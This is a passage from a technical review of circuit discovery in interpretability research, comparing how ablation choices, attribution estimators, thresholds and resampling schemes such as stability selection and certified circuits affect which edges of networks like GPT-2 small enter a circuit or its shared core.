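In five combinations of task and network, the median circuit is the same as the one found by standard EAP-IG with corrupted activations. Overlap with the median therefore shows how much the circuit changes when one setting differs from that baseline. The table covers four of the five. In the fifth, SVA in GPT-2 small, the baseline circuit is a single edge, and all but one of the changes produced the same circuit.

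| Change from the baseline | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Llama | SVA, Llama | SVA, Llama Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activations as replacements | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Averages for each token position | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| EAP | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| EAP-IG, interpolating activations | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Slopes at the two endpoints only | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
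| Median score over prompts | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.84 |

The top two rows change the ablation, and therefore the effect being measured. The next three change the estimator but not the effect, because Méloux and colleagues treat all these methods as estimators of the same patching effect. In every column, each change of estimator altered the circuit more than either change of ablation did. Differences in the effect being measured therefore can't explain the lowest overlaps in this table. Some of the estimates must be inaccurate, or the selection step must be magnifying small differences between them.

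The selection step clearly matters in one case, Llama on IOI. Using only the slopes at the two endpoints gave a circuit of 448 edges, while the baseline had seven. Their overlap of 0.02 is 7/448 rounded, the value for a larger circuit that contains all seven baseline edges. The strict core would then be the whole baseline circuit, even though the overlap is close to zero.

Changing the ablation sometimes has a large effect. On Greater-Than in Llama Instruct, switching from overall averages to averages for each token position produced a circuit whose overlap with the original was 0.30, and raised the disagreement with the full network from 19% to 41%.

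Méloux and colleagues also varied several settings at once for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, including how they resampled the prompts. Together, the resulting 330 circuits used only 464 of the network's 32,491 edges, which is far from random. No edge appeared in every circuit, so the strict core is empty. The most common edge, from the eleventh MLP block to the output, appeared in 91.5% of the circuits. The majority core consists of the 42 edges that appeared in more than half.

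### Does the ablation define the task?

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, had already argued that a set of prompts doesn't define a task until the researcher specifies the ablation and the metric. They list six choices in an ablation experiment:

- how finely to divide the network
- whether to ablate components, edges or whole paths
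- what value to substitute
- which token positions to change
- whether to remove a signal or restore it
- whether to act on the circuit or on everything outside it

Of the seven earlier studies they reviewed, no two made the same six choices.

They retested the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand. The original test used mean ablation of whole heads, and the circuit recovered 87% of the full network's logit difference. Ablating edges instead of heads raised the score substantially. Resampling activations lowered it, and so did ablating at every token position rather than only those outside the circuit. With edge ablation at specific positions, which best matches what Wang and colleagues proposed, the median score was well above 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full network does.

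Dividing the circuit's average logit difference by the network's gave a lower score than computing the percentage for each prompt and averaging the results. All these tests use one fixed circuit, but a search that stops at a target score would probably return a different circuit under each scoring method. This may partly explain why the metric had the largest effect in Mahale's study.

A metric can also miss an effect completely. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), an audit of single-head ablation in GPT-2 small, points out that accuracy can't fall further once it is at its floor, so a head can seem unimportant only because the network was already failing. The audit also found that the implementation of zero ablation matters, so two studies that both report using it may have made different interventions.

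Miller and colleagues tested whether different circuits could all be correct by using networks whose algorithm they knew. The networks came from Tracr, a compiler that turns a written program into a tiny transformer. One program outputs, at each position in a text, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". Its transformer has an attention head that needs the position of each character, which it receives through an edge from the input.

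Positions are the same in every text, so resampling this edge replaces the position information with an identical copy, and the output doesn't change. Zero ablation removes the information, and the program fails. The edge therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling, and neither result is an error.

Conmy and colleagues tested three search algorithms on this network. The algorithms used resampling or an approximation to it, but their results were compared with the circuit required under zero ablation, and none recovered it fully. Miller and colleagues later adapted two of the algorithms to work with edges and compared the results of all three with the circuit required under resampling. All three recovered it perfectly.

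This is strong evidence for the reply in the case of zero ablation versus resampling, because the network contains one known program and the choice of ablation still determines which edges belong in its circuit. The same reasoning applies to IOI, where zero ablation can remove the signal that the next word should be a name, while mean ablation usually preserves it. A researcher has to decide whether producing that signal is part of the task.

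### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose a standard way to choose the value that replaces an ablated component. They ask how well the network could perform without the component if everything else stayed the same. Ablation can harm performance through deletion, which removes what the component conveys about the current input, or through spoofing, which adds false information, for example when a resampled head output carries a name from another sentence. Only deletion reflects what the component contributes, so they look for the replacement that causes the least harm beyond deletion.

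Optimal ablation replaces a component with the constant a* that minimises

g(a) = E[L(M(X, a), M(X))],

where M(X) is the network's normal output on a random prompt X, M(X, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L measures the difference between the two outputs.

Li and Janson prove that the expected loss of optimal ablation is no higher than that of any other ablation whose replacement value is independent of the current input. Let g(a) be the expected loss when a component's output is replaced with the constant a. Optimal ablation uses the value that minimizes g, and the loss of any other such ablation is an average of g over the values it substitutes, which can't be below that minimum. Suppose a component outputs 0 on half the prompts and 2 on the other half, with g(0) = 0.9, g(1) = 0.3 and g(2) = 0.5. Zero ablation has an expected loss of 0.9, resampling has (0.9 + 0.5)/2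 = 0.7, and mean ablation, which substitutes 1, has 0.3. Optimal ablation has a loss of at most 0.3.

In practice, the measured loss depends heavily on the ablation method. For the median component of GPT-2 small on IOI, the loss under optimal ablation was 11% of that under zero ablation, 33% of that under mean ablation and 18% of that under resampling. Li and Janson attribute the extra loss under the other methods entirely to spoofing. Their resampling uses values from an unrelated prompt of the same task. They consider matched corrupted prompts separately, and the component ranking from optimal ablation was closer to the ranking from those prompts than any other method's was (a rank correlation of 0.91, against 0.59 for zero ablation).

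Optimal ablation also gives small circuits much lower loss. At 1,000 edges, the best IOI circuits had 32% less loss than with matched corrupted prompts, 62% less than with mean ablation and 88% less than with resampling. Optimal ablation also narrowed the gap between hand-found and optimised circuits. Under the other ablations, optimised IOI circuits with fewer edges than the hand-found circuit had about 84% less loss. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size as the hand-found one had only 29% less.

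This is a good argument for optimal ablation when the goal is to measure how much a component's information about the current input matters, but other goals are also reasonable. Like mean ablation, optimal ablation can miss an edge that carries only what all the prompts have in common. Patching from a matched prompt is a narrower test, because it removes one piece of information and preserves most of the others.

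The best constants also depend on which edges are in the circuit, so Li and Janson train them together with the edge masks. A constant can't supply the right name for a particular prompt, but it may change how later components respond. The trained circuit could then work partly because of conditions that never occur in the intact network.

The 73.2% is an average over pairs, so adding specifications that mostly give the most common statement would lower it. Mahale describes the figure as a lower bound for the full set of defensible choices because the library used doesn't include optimal ablation, but that doesn't follow.

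### Do different corruptions find different mechanisms?

Corruptions can vary in strength as well as content. Méloux and colleagues corrupted inputs to GPT-2 small by adding random noise to the vectors that represent the tokens, at nine amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. The set of important components changed as the noise grew stronger, and the overlap between circuits varied most, relative to its average, at an amplitude of about 0.2.

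They acknowledge that changing the amplitude changes what is being identified, from components that transmit small deviations in the input to components that transmit large ones. The sweep therefore shows that a circuit found at one amplitude may not describe how the network handles deviations of another size, not that any one circuit is wrong.

In an experiment on Google's Gemma-2-2B, *CircuitSteer* (2026) changed only the contrasting prompts, which the method uses to pick out features specific to a behaviour. On a toxicity task, replacing them with general web text reduced the edge overlap to 0.07. The researchers also used each circuit to build steering vectors, which shift the network's behaviour when added to its activations. These vectors stayed fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.60 (1 means the same direction), and had similar effects on the output.

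Another task in the same experiment, on sycophancy, used multiple-choice questions. When the contrasting text was not in this format, the method couldn't separate features of sycophancy from features of multiple-choice questions, and discovery failed. The new contrast had changed what was being tested to something the researchers didn't intend.

Different corruptions can also lead to circuits with much the same mechanism. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) studies how protein language models detect repeated segments in a sequence. The researchers searched for circuits in one such model, ESM-3, using four ways of corrupting the sequences, and tested the circuits found with each corruption on the others. They concluded that the choice of corruption affected how compact the circuit was more than the underlying mechanism.

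So the reply explains why circuits from two corruptions may differ, but it doesn't imply that they will. Testing each circuit under the other's corruption, as in the ESM-3 experiment, can help distinguish the possibilities. If both circuits work under both corruptions, low overlap isn't good evidence that the corruptions trace different mechanisms. If each circuit works only under its own corruption, the two questions probably do have different answers.

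### Which choices change the question?

The settings in these studies can be sorted by what they affect.

| Choice | Effect |
|---|---|
| Ablation and corruption distribution | Changes which information the test removes |
| Metric | Changes which aspect of the output counts |
| Components, edges or token positions | Changes which parts of the network the test can distinguish |
| Mean or median over prompts | Changes whether rare, large effects count |
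| Sampling seed | Changes only the estimate |
| EAP, EAP-IG, CEAP or exact patching | Changes only the estimate, if the target is the patching effect |
| Prompt variant | Changes the question if the variants use different circuits |
| Search algorithm | Can change either |
| Size threshold | Changes how much of the result the researcher keeps |

The effect of the search algorithm is hard to compare with that of the other factors because algorithms select edges by different criteria. EAP scores each edge individually, with the rest of the network intact. ACDC tests each edge after it has already removed others, so the edges it keeps are a set that works together. If two heads can substitute for each other, EAP may rank both low, while ACDC removes one and then has to keep the other.

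Li and Janson compared ACDC with their own algorithm, which trains edge masks. Both used the same task, loss and matched corrupted prompts, so researchers can judge which searched better. The mask-training algorithm found a 385-edge IOI circuit with 52% fewer edges than the smallest ACDC circuit of comparable loss. ACDC's search had therefore failed to find a much smaller circuit that met the same criterion.

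If two researchers use the same ranking of edges but set the threshold to keep different numbers of them, their circuits have low overlap only because they differ in size. Comparing the rankings, or keeping the same number of edges from each, removes this disagreement without new experiments. A threshold on faithfulness is more complicated, because the circuit's size then also depends on the ablation and the metric.

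Choices that affect only the estimate can be checked against a correct answer. Researchers can compute exact patching effects for some edges, or draw many more prompts, and see which estimates come closest. The estimators in the table from Méloux and colleagues could be compared this way. No such check can decide between zero ablation and resampling in the Tracr network, because both resulting circuits are correct.

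Mahale's study varied both kinds of choice together, so the 73.2% mixes estimation errors with legitimate differences between questions, in unknown proportions. The same mixing affects a shared core. Pooling zero-ablation and resampling circuits from the Tracr network gives a strict core that omits the edge carrying position information, although the program can't run without it. Computing a separate core for each question would keep that edge in the zero-ablation core, and comparing the two cores would show that its importance depends on the ablation.

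## How is a shared core computed, and what guarantees does it carry?

Once a researcher has settled which question a set of candidate circuits addresses, computing their core takes four steps.

1. Generate B candidates, for example by repeating the search on different samples of prompts.
2. Divide the number of candidates that contain each edge by B, which gives its inclusion frequency.
3. Keep the edges whose inclusion frequency reaches a cut-off c.
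4. Remove any edge that no longer lies on a path from the input to the output.

The strict core contains the edges that appear in every discovered circuit (a cut-off of 1), the majority core contains those that appear in more than half, and the union contains those that appear in at least one.

Hanna and colleagues apply step 4 to single circuits because a component with no incoming edges receives only corrupted input and might as well be absent. Voting on edges one at a time can create such components. Suppose half of the runs produce the path input → A → C → output and the other half produce input → B → C → output. The only edge in every circuit is C → output, but nothing in the core feeds C, so step 4 deletes that edge too. This leaves the core empty even though every circuit contains C.

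Some researchers compare candidates with a median circuit instead. One definition of the median is the candidate with the highest average overlap with the others. The table applies each rule to the candidates from the earlier example, A = {1, 2, 3, 4}, B = {1, 2, 3, 5} and C = {1, 2, 6, 7}. A disagreement is an edge that is in either the result or a candidate, but not both.

| Rule | Result | Total disagreements | As runs are added |
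|---|---|---|---|
| Strict core | {1, 2} | 6 | Can only shrink |
| Majority core | {1, 2, 3} | 5 | Settles down |
| Median circuit | A or B | 6 | Stays a circuit that a search returned |
| Union | All seven edges | 9 | Can only grow |

The majority core always has the fewest disagreements, because following the majority on each edge minimises the disagreements about that edge. The median circuit has a practical advantage because it is the only one of the four results that has already been through whatever test the search applied to its output.

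### Why the strict core shrinks

If a single run selects an edge with probability π, then B independent runs all select it with probability π^B. For example, an edge that appears in 90% of runs has a 0.9²⁵ ≈ 0.07 chance of appearing in every one of 25 runs.

| Chance of selection in one run | In all 5 runs | In all 25 runs | In all 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
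| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.006 |
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.00003 |

The size of a strict core therefore depends on how many circuits the researcher collected. Méloux and colleagues found no edge common to all 330 of their Greater-Than circuits, although one edge appeared in 91.5% of them. If the runs were independent, the probability of an edge that common appearing in all 330 would be about 2 in 10 trillion. The empty core was close to inevitable, so it is poor evidence that the circuits had nothing in common.

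A cut-off below 1 avoids this problem, because adding runs only makes each edge's inclusion frequency a better estimate of π. With 100 runs and a cut-off of 0.9, an edge with π = 0.95 enters the core about 99% of the time, and an edge with π = 0.80 enters less than 1% of the time. Edges with π close to 0.9 still enter roughly half the time.

### Stability selection

Statisticians had already faced this problem when using a small number of samples to choose which of several thousand genes predict an outcome. In *Stability Selection*, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008) propose running any selection method on about 100 random subsamples, each containing half of the data, and keeping the variables selected in at least a fraction c of them. They report that results vary little for values of c between 0.6 and 0.9.

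Under certain assumptions, they also prove a limit on V, the number of variables kept by mistake:

E[V] ≤ q² / ((2c − 1)p),

where q is the average number of variables selected per run and p is the number available. For circuits of 200 edges in GPT-2 small, with a cut-off of 0.9, the limit is 200²/(0.8 × 32,491), or about 1.5 false edges. It rises to 6.2 if the cut-off is 0.6, and to 9.6 if each run selects 500 edges and the cut-off stays at 0.9. At a cut-off of one half the formula divides by zero, so it gives a simple majority core no protection.

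The argument behind the formula has four steps, shown here with the same numbers.

1. Split the prompts into two halves and search each one, then repeat this with many random splits. An edge can appear in 90% of all the searches only if both halves select it in at least 80% of the splits.
2. If the search is no worse than random guessing and treats all false edges alike, one half selects a given false edge with probability at most q/p, or 0.6%. The halves have no prompts in common, so both select it with probability at most (q/p)², or about 0.004%.
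3. By Markov's inequality, a fraction that averages 0.004% reaches 80% with probability at most 0.004%/0.8, or about 0.005%.
4. Across 32,491 edges, that comes to about 1.5.

The result is an expected count, which can exceed one, as *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) points out. An expected count of 1.5 false edges hardly matters in a core of 60 edges, but could be half of a core of three. The same paper advises making q large enough for a run to select every true variable. This conflicts with keeping the limit low, because the limit grows with the square of q.

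Step 2 assumes that the false edges are exchangeable, meaning that swapping their labels would not change how likely the search is to select them. This is the assumption most likely to fail for circuits. Meinshausen and Bühlmann concede that it is stronger than one would wish, though the limit held up well in their tests on real data. A circuit search treats edges very unequally, and may favour those that complete a path or come from components with large outputs. If it selected the same 50 false edges in 95% of runs, nearly all of them would enter the core, and the formula would still give 1.5.

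*Variable selection with error control* (Shah and Samworth, 2011) removes this assumption by limiting a different number, that of core edges that a single run selects with probability θ or less. It draws the subsamples in pairs that share no data. The expected number of these low-probability edges in the core is then at most θ/(2c − 1) times the expected number in a single run, even with only one pair of subsamples. With θ = q/p the limit is again 1.5 edges, but it now covers only edges that a search would select less than 0.6% of the time. The limit is much weaker if it also has to cover edges that are selected more often. If 80 of the 200 edges in a typical run have a selection probability of 0.3 or less, the limit allows an expected 30 such edges in the core (0.3/0.8 × 80).

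Shah and Samworth also bound the number of frequently selected edges that the procedure misses, but only for cut-offs below one half, so the bound does not cover a core with a high cut-off.

### What is a false edge?

In regression, a variable is false if its true coefficient is zero. This definition works badly for a neural network, where few edges are likely to have an average effect of exactly zero. A researcher could call an edge false if its exact patching effect is below some minimum, but would also have to choose that minimum. Shah and Samworth argue that a precise division into signal and noise isn't helpful even in statistics, and that a resampling procedure can only find what its underlying method selects reliably.

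Stability selection therefore protects against sampling noise. But if EAP overestimates an edge on every prompt, the edge will appear in the circuit from every subsample and enter the core with a frequency of 1. The bound also requires the runs to differ by random subsampling of the data, so it doesn't cover a core computed over different ablations, metrics or thresholds.

Taking the strict core is known to work in one setting. Bolasso applies the Lasso (a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero) to bootstrap samples and keeps only the variables selected in every sample. Meinshausen and Bühlmann describe it as stability selection with a cut-off of 1. Bolasso finds the right variables as the data grows, provided that the number of variables stays fixed and the penalty on coefficients weakens at a particular rate. After selecting the variables, it refits the regression using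 only them. The equivalent for a circuit would be to test the core alone.

### Certified Circuits

*Certified Circuits* offers a guarantee about changes to the dataset. Its procedure deletes each example with probability d, runs a discovery method on the remaining examples, and repeats this 1,000 times. It certifies a component as in the circuit if its inclusion probability exceeds c, and as out if its exclusion probability exceeds c. Otherwise it abstains and leaves the component out of the final circuit. The components are neurons in the image models and edges in GPT-2 small.

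Since 1,000 runs only estimate these probabilities, a component has to pass a statistical test that corrects for the number of components. For 32,491 edges and c = 0.9, an edge needs about 950 of the 1,000 votes to enter the core, which leaves a margin for sampling error.

The guarantee covers up to r edits, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example:

r = log(1.5 − c) / log d, rounded down.

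The formula follows from comparing the original dataset with the edited one. With probability d^r, the random deletions remove every edited example, leaving the same data in both cases. The edits can therefore lower a component's inclusion probability by at most 1 − d^r. A component that started above c stays above one half if c − (1 − d^r) is at least 0.5, and solving this for r gives the formula. The image experiments used c = 0.95 and d = 0.6, which gives r = 1.

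The theorem in *Certified Circuits* states that a certified decision stays the same after any permitted edit, but the proof shows only that the majority vote does. A certified component could therefore drop out of the certified circuit after such an edit. For example, replacing one image could lower a neuron's inclusion probability from 0.96 to 0.56 in the worst case. Most runs would still select the neuron, but the procedure would abstain.

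For GPT-2 small the certified radius is much larger, at 8 to 59 edits to a dataset of 100 prompts, because each run deletes 95 or 99% of the prompts. At 99%, a run has one prompt on average, and about 37% of runs have none. The published algorithm has no separate step for an empty dataset, so it is unclear how an edge could get the required 85 to 95% of the votes when so many runs are empty. If the search redraws empty samples, the deletions are no longer independent and the formula for r doesn't strictly apply. Either way, these circuits tend to contain edges that the search finds from almost any single prompt, so they are closer to a core over prompts than to a circuit for the average effect.

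The table compares certified circuits with circuits found by running the same discovery method once. The image results are for ResNet-101, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because such classifiers mislabel them. Sizes are percentages of all components, taken where each type of circuit was most accurate.

| Test | Accuracy, single run | Accuracy, certified | Size, single run | Size, certified |
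|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 83% | 95% | 70% | 34% |
| ImageNet-A | 60% | 94% | 40% | 34% |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 100% | 100% | 30% | 13% |
| Greater-Than, GPT-2 small | 100% | 100% | 4% | 1% |

The image accuracies are limited evidence of an improvement, because each circuit is for one class, such as "African crocodile", and the researchers tested it only on photographs of that class. A circuit that always output "African crocodile" would score 100%. The full network is right on only 7% of the ImageNet-A photographs, so a circuit that scores 94% on them is not reproducing the network's behavior. The GPT-2 results are better evidence, because the certified circuits need far fewer edges for the same accuracy. However, the IOI circuit still has about 4,200 edges, and the researchers chose the best values of c and d separately for each task.

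With a high cut-off, certified circuits were more accurate on all five image datasets than a simple majority vote over the same 1,000 runs, which in turn was more accurate than a single run. *Certified Circuits* also reports a mean overlap of 0.973 between 40 repetitions with different random seeds. The repetitions used the same photographs and changed only the random deletions, so the figure shows that 1,000 runs are enough to estimate the votes, but not how much the circuit would change with new photographs.

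### Using the bootstrap to filter edges

Resampling can also be done before there are any circuits to vote on. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, computed EAP-IG scores on ten bootstrap samples and checked whether each edge's score kept the same sign. Scores are positive for edges that help the task and negative for edges that work against it. For IOI in GPT-2 small, 9.1% of edges changed sign across samples. The researchers removed edges whose sign was unreliable, then built a single circuit from the rest.

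To decide which edges were reliable, they computed a confidence interval for each edge's mean score,

mean ± 1.96 × s/√10,

where s is the standard deviation of its ten scores. This interval is narrower than it should be. Each bootstrap score is already an average over a whole dataset, so s itself estimates the score's standard error, and dividing by √10 only measures how well ten resamples pin down the bootstrap average. If an edge has a mean score of 0.10 and s is also 0.10, the published interval runs from 0.04 to 0.16 and excludes zero. The usual bootstrap interval, 0.10 ± 0.196, includes it. The filter therefore keeps some edges whose sign the data leaves uncertain.

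Filtering out unstable edges can make a circuit better at its task but less like the full network. The researchers tested the filter on six combinations of model and task, using two measures from a standard benchmark. One rewards circuits for performing the task well, even if they outperform the full network. The other penalises any departure from the full network's behaviour, including better performance. Compared with unfiltered selection on the validation data, the filter alone improved the first measure in all six combinations and worsened the second in four. For IOI in Qwen-2.5, the distance from the full network's behaviour rose from 0.025 to 0.285.

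*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes another team in the same competition that, instead of voting, averaged each edge's scores across several discovery methods and applied the cut-off once, to the average. The team's best version combined three variants of EAP with edge pruning. On the measure that rewards task performance, it scored 2.43 for IOI in GPT-2 small, against 1.85 for EAP-IG alone. The team tested it on only three combinations of model and task, and on one of them the improvement was slight (1.19 against 1.16).

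Averaging keeps information that voting discards. If the cut-off is 0.10 and three methods score an edge at 0.09, 0.30 and 0.30, a strict core drops the edge, but averaging keeps it because the mean is 0.23. Averaging can also keep an edge that only one method supports, since scores of 0.90, 0 and 0 average 0.30. An average is meaningful only if the methods estimate the same effect, as the EAP variants do.

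### CIRCUS and nested thresholds

*CIRCUS* computes a core across pruning settings instead of across data. It prunes one attribution graph repeatedly, each time with a node threshold and an edge threshold that set how much of the total influence on the output the remaining nodes and edges must account for. Edges that survive every pruning form the core. The method classifies edges with medium stability and high influence as contingent, and treats those with low stability and low influence as noise. Because all the prunings reuse the same graph, finding the core takes almost no extra computation.

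The table shows the results for one prompt with three pairs of thresholds.

| Graph | Edges | Retained influence |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds 0.6 and 0.95 | 625 | 0.78 |
| Thresholds 0.8 and 0.98 | 6,917 | 0.88 |
| Thresholds 0.9 and 0.99 | 25,478 | 0.93 |
| Strict core | 625 | 0.78 |
| Union | 25,478 | 0.93 |
| 625 most influential edges of the union | 625 | 0.73 |

Both thresholds rise together, so the three graphs are nested and the strict core is simply the smallest one, with 625 edges. Removing the tightest setting gives a core of 6,917 edges, which is the next graph up. The reported result that the core is about 40 times smaller than the union is therefore a comparison of the tightest setting with the loosest. *CIRCUS* describes the average overlap of 0.13 between the graphs as high disagreement. But the overlaps are exactly the ratios of the graphs' sizes (625/25,478, 625/6,917 and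 6,917/25,478), so the settings differ only in how much they prune.

A second, more informative run pruned the same attribution graph with every combination of five node thresholds and five edge thresholds, which gave 25 prunings. The strict core had 180 edges and retained 0.72 of the influence. If these prunings had also been nested, the core would have been the 625-edge graph produced by the tightest thresholds. So some edges must pass the edge threshold in a small graph and fail it in a larger one. This could happen if the pruning measures each edge's share of influence after removing nodes, because the influence is then split among more edges when more nodes remain.

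The 25 settings also illustrate how a strict core shrinks as settings are added. *CIRCUS* resampled them with replacement and reports a 95% interval of 180 to 265 edges for the size of the core. The interval begins at the original estimate because a resample can omit settings but not add new ones, and omitting settings never makes a strict core smaller. The interval does not show how many edges the core would lose with further settings.

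### Does agreement across thresholds add information?

Varying the threshold on a score mostly reproduces the score in coarser units. Suppose three runs keep the edges that score above 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. An edge that scores 0.25 has an inclusion frequency of 2/3, and so does every other edge between 0.2 and 0.3. The relation is looser when node and edge thresholds are crossed, but both sets of scores still come from one attribution run, and any error in that run affects every candidate. *CIRCUS* reports that edges found in all three settings have about 70 times the average influence of those found in only one, but we would expect this whether or not the attribution is right.

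In the last row of the table, the core retains more influence than the 625 edges ranked highest by influence (0.78 against 0.73), which seems to answer the objection. This is possible because retained influence in *CIRCUS* depends on which paths remain. If it were the sum of the scores used for the ranking, no set of 625 edges could retain more than the top 625. Suppose a node receives 0.25 of the influence through one edge and passes it on through ten edges that carry 0.025 each. A ranking may keep the large edge and cut the ten small ones, leaving no path onward from the node. Pruning whole nodes first is less likely to cause this, and the core's 625 edges connect only 61 nodes.

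The comparison is therefore between two ways of pruning to the same size, and the better graph came from one setting alone. *CIRCUS* also ran a fairer test of whether agreement helps, multiplying each edge's influence by its stability and ranking the edges again at several sizes. The benefit was small and depended on the size of the circuit. Retained influence rose from 0.67 to 0.71 with 400 edges, stayed at 0.73 with 625, and fell from 0.86 to 0.84 with 2,500.

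Patching the original model is a more independent check, because it doesn't use the attribution scores to measure success. For 20 prompts, the researcher set a random half of the model's internal states to zero, where each state is the residual stream at one layer and token position. Restoring the states at the core's locations raised the correct token's logit by 19.4 on average. Restoring the same number of random states raised it by 6.8, and restoring states outside the core from similar layers and positions raised it by 1.6. The core did better than these matched states on 17 of the 20 prompts. *CIRCUS* gives the maximum recovery as 22.2, so the core achieved about 87% of it.

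The advantage was less consistent when the researcher replaced states with those from a different prompt instead of zeros. The core recovered 7.3 and the matched states 0.4, but the core did better on only 13 of 20 prompts, which could easily be chance (p = 0.26). Restoring a residual stream also restores everything the model has written at that location, including features and edges that the core leaves out. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the core identifies important locations in the model, but it doesn't test the 625 edges.

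## Why can circuits that barely overlap perform the same task?

Suppose a network gives the right answer whenever component s works together with either a or b. The circuits {s, a} and {s, b} are both sufficient and minimal, meaning that no smaller part of either one is sufficient. Two searches could each find a different one of these circuits without making a mistake, even though the circuits' Jaccard overlap is only 1/3.

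The strict core of the two circuits is {s}. Every sufficient circuit contains s, but s can't do the task alone.

The majority core depends on how often the search selects each alternative. If the search picks a in 70% of runs and b in the other 30%, the majority core over many runs is {s, a}, which can perform the task. But the preference for a may come from the search algorithm. ACDC, for example, always keeps a if it tests b first. With three equally common alternatives, none would appear in more than half of the runs, and the majority core would be {s} again.

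If components a and b can each do the whole task alone, the minimal circuits are {a} and {b}. These circuits share no components, so the strict core is empty even though every search found a working circuit.

### Which components can no circuit do without?

A component is indispensable if every sufficient circuit contains it. The indispensable components are exactly those that all minimal sufficient circuits share. Every minimal circuit contains all the indispensable components because it is sufficient. Conversely, every sufficient circuit contains a minimal one, so it contains any component that all minimal circuits share.

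Researchers usually have only some of the sufficient circuits. If each circuit they have really is sufficient, the strict core of those circuits contains every indispensable component. It may also contain dispensable components that are missing from a sufficient circuit they haven't found.

Researchers can find the indispensable components much faster if adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) calls a faithfulness test with this property monotonic. Under a monotonic test, researchers can ablate each component of the full network on its own. If the network fails without a component, every smaller circuit without it fails too, so the component is indispensable. GPT-2 small would need 32,491 such tests, one for each edge.

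This shortcut fails when components interfere with one another. Hadad and colleagues illustrate interference with a toy network that has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components:

- v₁ outputs x₂
- v₂ and v₃ each output x₁
- v₄ and v₅ each output 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ, and 0 otherwise
- v₆ always outputs 0

The network outputs 1 if an odd number of the components output 1, which makes its output equal to x₂. The circuit {v₁} computes x₂, and so does {v₂, v₄}, because the two contributions from x₁ cancel. These circuits share no components, so no component is indispensable. Yet ablating any one of the first five components breaks the full network. Without v₁, the others cancel and the output is always 0. Without any one of v₂ to v₅, the contribution it would have cancelled remains.

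Of the 64 possible circuits in this network, 16 compute the right output, and five of those are minimal. A search that starts from the full network and removes one component at a time finds none of the minimal circuits. It removes v₆ and then stops because removing any one of the remaining five components breaks the circuit, even though four of them are unnecessary.

Hadad and colleagues prove that this kind of search always ends at a minimal circuit if the test is monotonic. They also describe a test that is monotonic under certain conditions. To pass it, the circuit must match the network whatever values the components outside the circuit take within a chosen range. Under those conditions, adding a component to the circuit only replaces an arbitrary value with the component's own, which the test already covered.

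In small image classifiers, only 38 to 58% of the circuits found with zero ablation passed the test, depending on the dataset. The test takes about 90 minutes per circuit for a CIFAR-10 classifier, and its software does not yet handle transformers well. The usual tests for language models are not monotonic. In the IOI task, for example, two heads make the right answer less likely, so adding one of them to a circuit that barely passes can make it fail.

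### How hard is it to find every minimal circuit?

The number of minimal circuits can grow exponentially with the number of steps in a task. If a task has 30 steps and either of two components can perform each step, the 60 components form 2³⁰ minimal circuits, or about a billion.

Finding even one small circuit can be hard. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) prove that many versions of the search for a sufficient circuit in a multilayer perceptron are NP-hard, so no algorithm is likely to solve every case in a reasonable time. One version is to find a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the network on a single input. The search is still hard in shallow networks, and many of the hard versions are also hard to approximate. These are worst-case results, so the search may be easier in particular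 networks.

Adolfi and colleagues call the components shared by all minimal sufficient circuits the "necessary circuit". They treat finding the components whose ablation breaks the full network as a separate problem. The two sets can differ. In the toy network, ablating v₁ breaks the network even though some sufficient circuits don't include it.

Some weaker questions take much less computation to answer. A binary search can find a sufficient circuit with at least one component whose removal breaks it. The number of tests grows with the logarithm of the network's size, and would be about 15 for GPT-2 small. However, the circuit's other components may be superfluous, and another circuit may not need the component that the search identified.

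Hadad and colleagues also look for blocking sets. A blocking set is a group of components of which every sufficient circuit contains at least one. In the first example, the smallest blocking sets are {s} and {a, b}. They prove that, for monotonic tests, the smallest sufficient circuits are the smallest sets with at least one member from every blocking set. In this example, those are {s, a} and {s, b}.

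A strict core can fail because it contains only indispensable components, which are blocking sets of size one, and may include nothing from the larger blocking sets. If researchers also reported blocking sets of size two, such as {a, b}, readers would learn that the circuit needs either a or b. But GPT-2 small has about 528 million pairs of edges, so testing them all is impractical. Hadad and colleagues looked for blocking sets of up to three components in their small image networks. The results gave a minimum size for any sufficient circuit, and some of the circuits from their greedy search matched it.

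Makou and colleagues cite earlier work that exhaustively enumerated candidate explanations in toy networks. Several different circuits met the field's usual criteria, as did several interpretations of the circuits and several ways to match an algorithm's variables to parts of the network. Results from such small networks can prove that an explanation need not be unique, but they are weak evidence about how many circuits a language model has.

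### Two IOI circuits that share 4% of their edges

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched directly for alternative circuits in GPT-2 small. They trained edge masks so that the selected edges could perform the task with all others set to zero, and called the resulting circuits sheaves. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges.

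On IOI this produced two circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both with 100% accuracy. They share 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 edges, so the overlap is about twice the chance level, though Chen and colleagues describe it as close to chance. On the other benchmark tasks, the pairs overlapped by 5 to 11%.

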